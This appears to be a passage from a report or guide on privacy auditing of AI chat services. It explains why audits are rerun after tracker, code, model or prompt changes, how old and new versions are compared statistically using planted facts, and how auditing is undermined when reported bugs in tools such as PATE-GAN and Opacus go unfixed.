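The study covered free accounts on the web, from one location in the United States, with all tracking accepted. Results may differ for users who refuse tracking or use a phone app. The researchers found no titles or prompts going to trackers on some sites, including Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The study cannot rule out sharing between companies' own servers, because a test of browser traffic cannot detect it.

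### Retesting after a change

The tracker results were already out of date when they appeared. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers responsible during the study, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it. New leaks can appear just as quickly, because a marketing team can add a tracker without changing the model or telling its auditors.

A new version of a program can introduce privacy bugs that the earlier version didn't have. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes one such bug in JAM, another method for generating synthetic data. JAM scores statistics to choose which ones to publish, and one person's record can change a score by up to 4. The original research code used the correct figure, but a later version in a different software package used one that was too low. Developers seem to have introduced the error when they moved the code. Someone who had audited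 only the original would have had no reason to suspect the new version.

Changing the model can matter even more. In the CLIOPATRA experiments, four small models were given the same instructions to describe a conversation without personal details. The patient's age still appeared in 2% of Gemma's descriptions, 22% of Claude's, 35% of Llama's and 44% of Qwen's. A company that switched from Gemma to Qwen with the same prompt would leak ages about 20 times as often at this stage. It may have to switch, because providers withdraw old models, as Anthropic did with the model the checker used when it scored 98%.

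Prompts change too, sometimes by accident. Tamkin and colleagues mention that an earlier version of the checker's prompt contained "scontentummary" instead of "content". The typo may have had no effect, but the only way to know is to run both versions on the same examples.

#### Comparing the old and new versions

Testers can detect a change more easily if they give both versions the same planted facts. Suppose the old version leaks 10 facts out of 1,000 and the new one leaks 20, with five facts leaking from both. Then five facts leak only from the old version and 15 only from the new one. If the update made no difference, each of those 20 facts would be equally likely to leak from either version. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then occur only about 4% of the time, so the update has probably made the leak worse.

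Language models rarely give the same output twice, so testers should also compare a few runs of the old version with each other to see how much the number of leaks varies when nothing has changed.

A full audit after every small update would be too expensive, but many of the tests are inexpensive and can run automatically before each release. These include canary searches, browser traffic checks and the method from *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, which is designed to run alongside a programmer's ordinary software tests. The company can save planted-conversation attacks and large membership tests for a new model, a new pipeline or a rewritten prompt. Browser traffic also needs checking on a regular schedule, because a tracking company can change its own script at any time.

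An audit doesn't protect anyone if developers ignore its findings. Researchers who audited PATE-GAN reported the bugs they found to all six teams in June 2024, and none had fixed them by February 2025. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, still uses the exact number of training records in a way that can reveal whether one person is in a small dataset, more than two years after someone reported a similar issue. When a company fixes a leak, it should keep the example that exposed the leak and rerun it on every later version.
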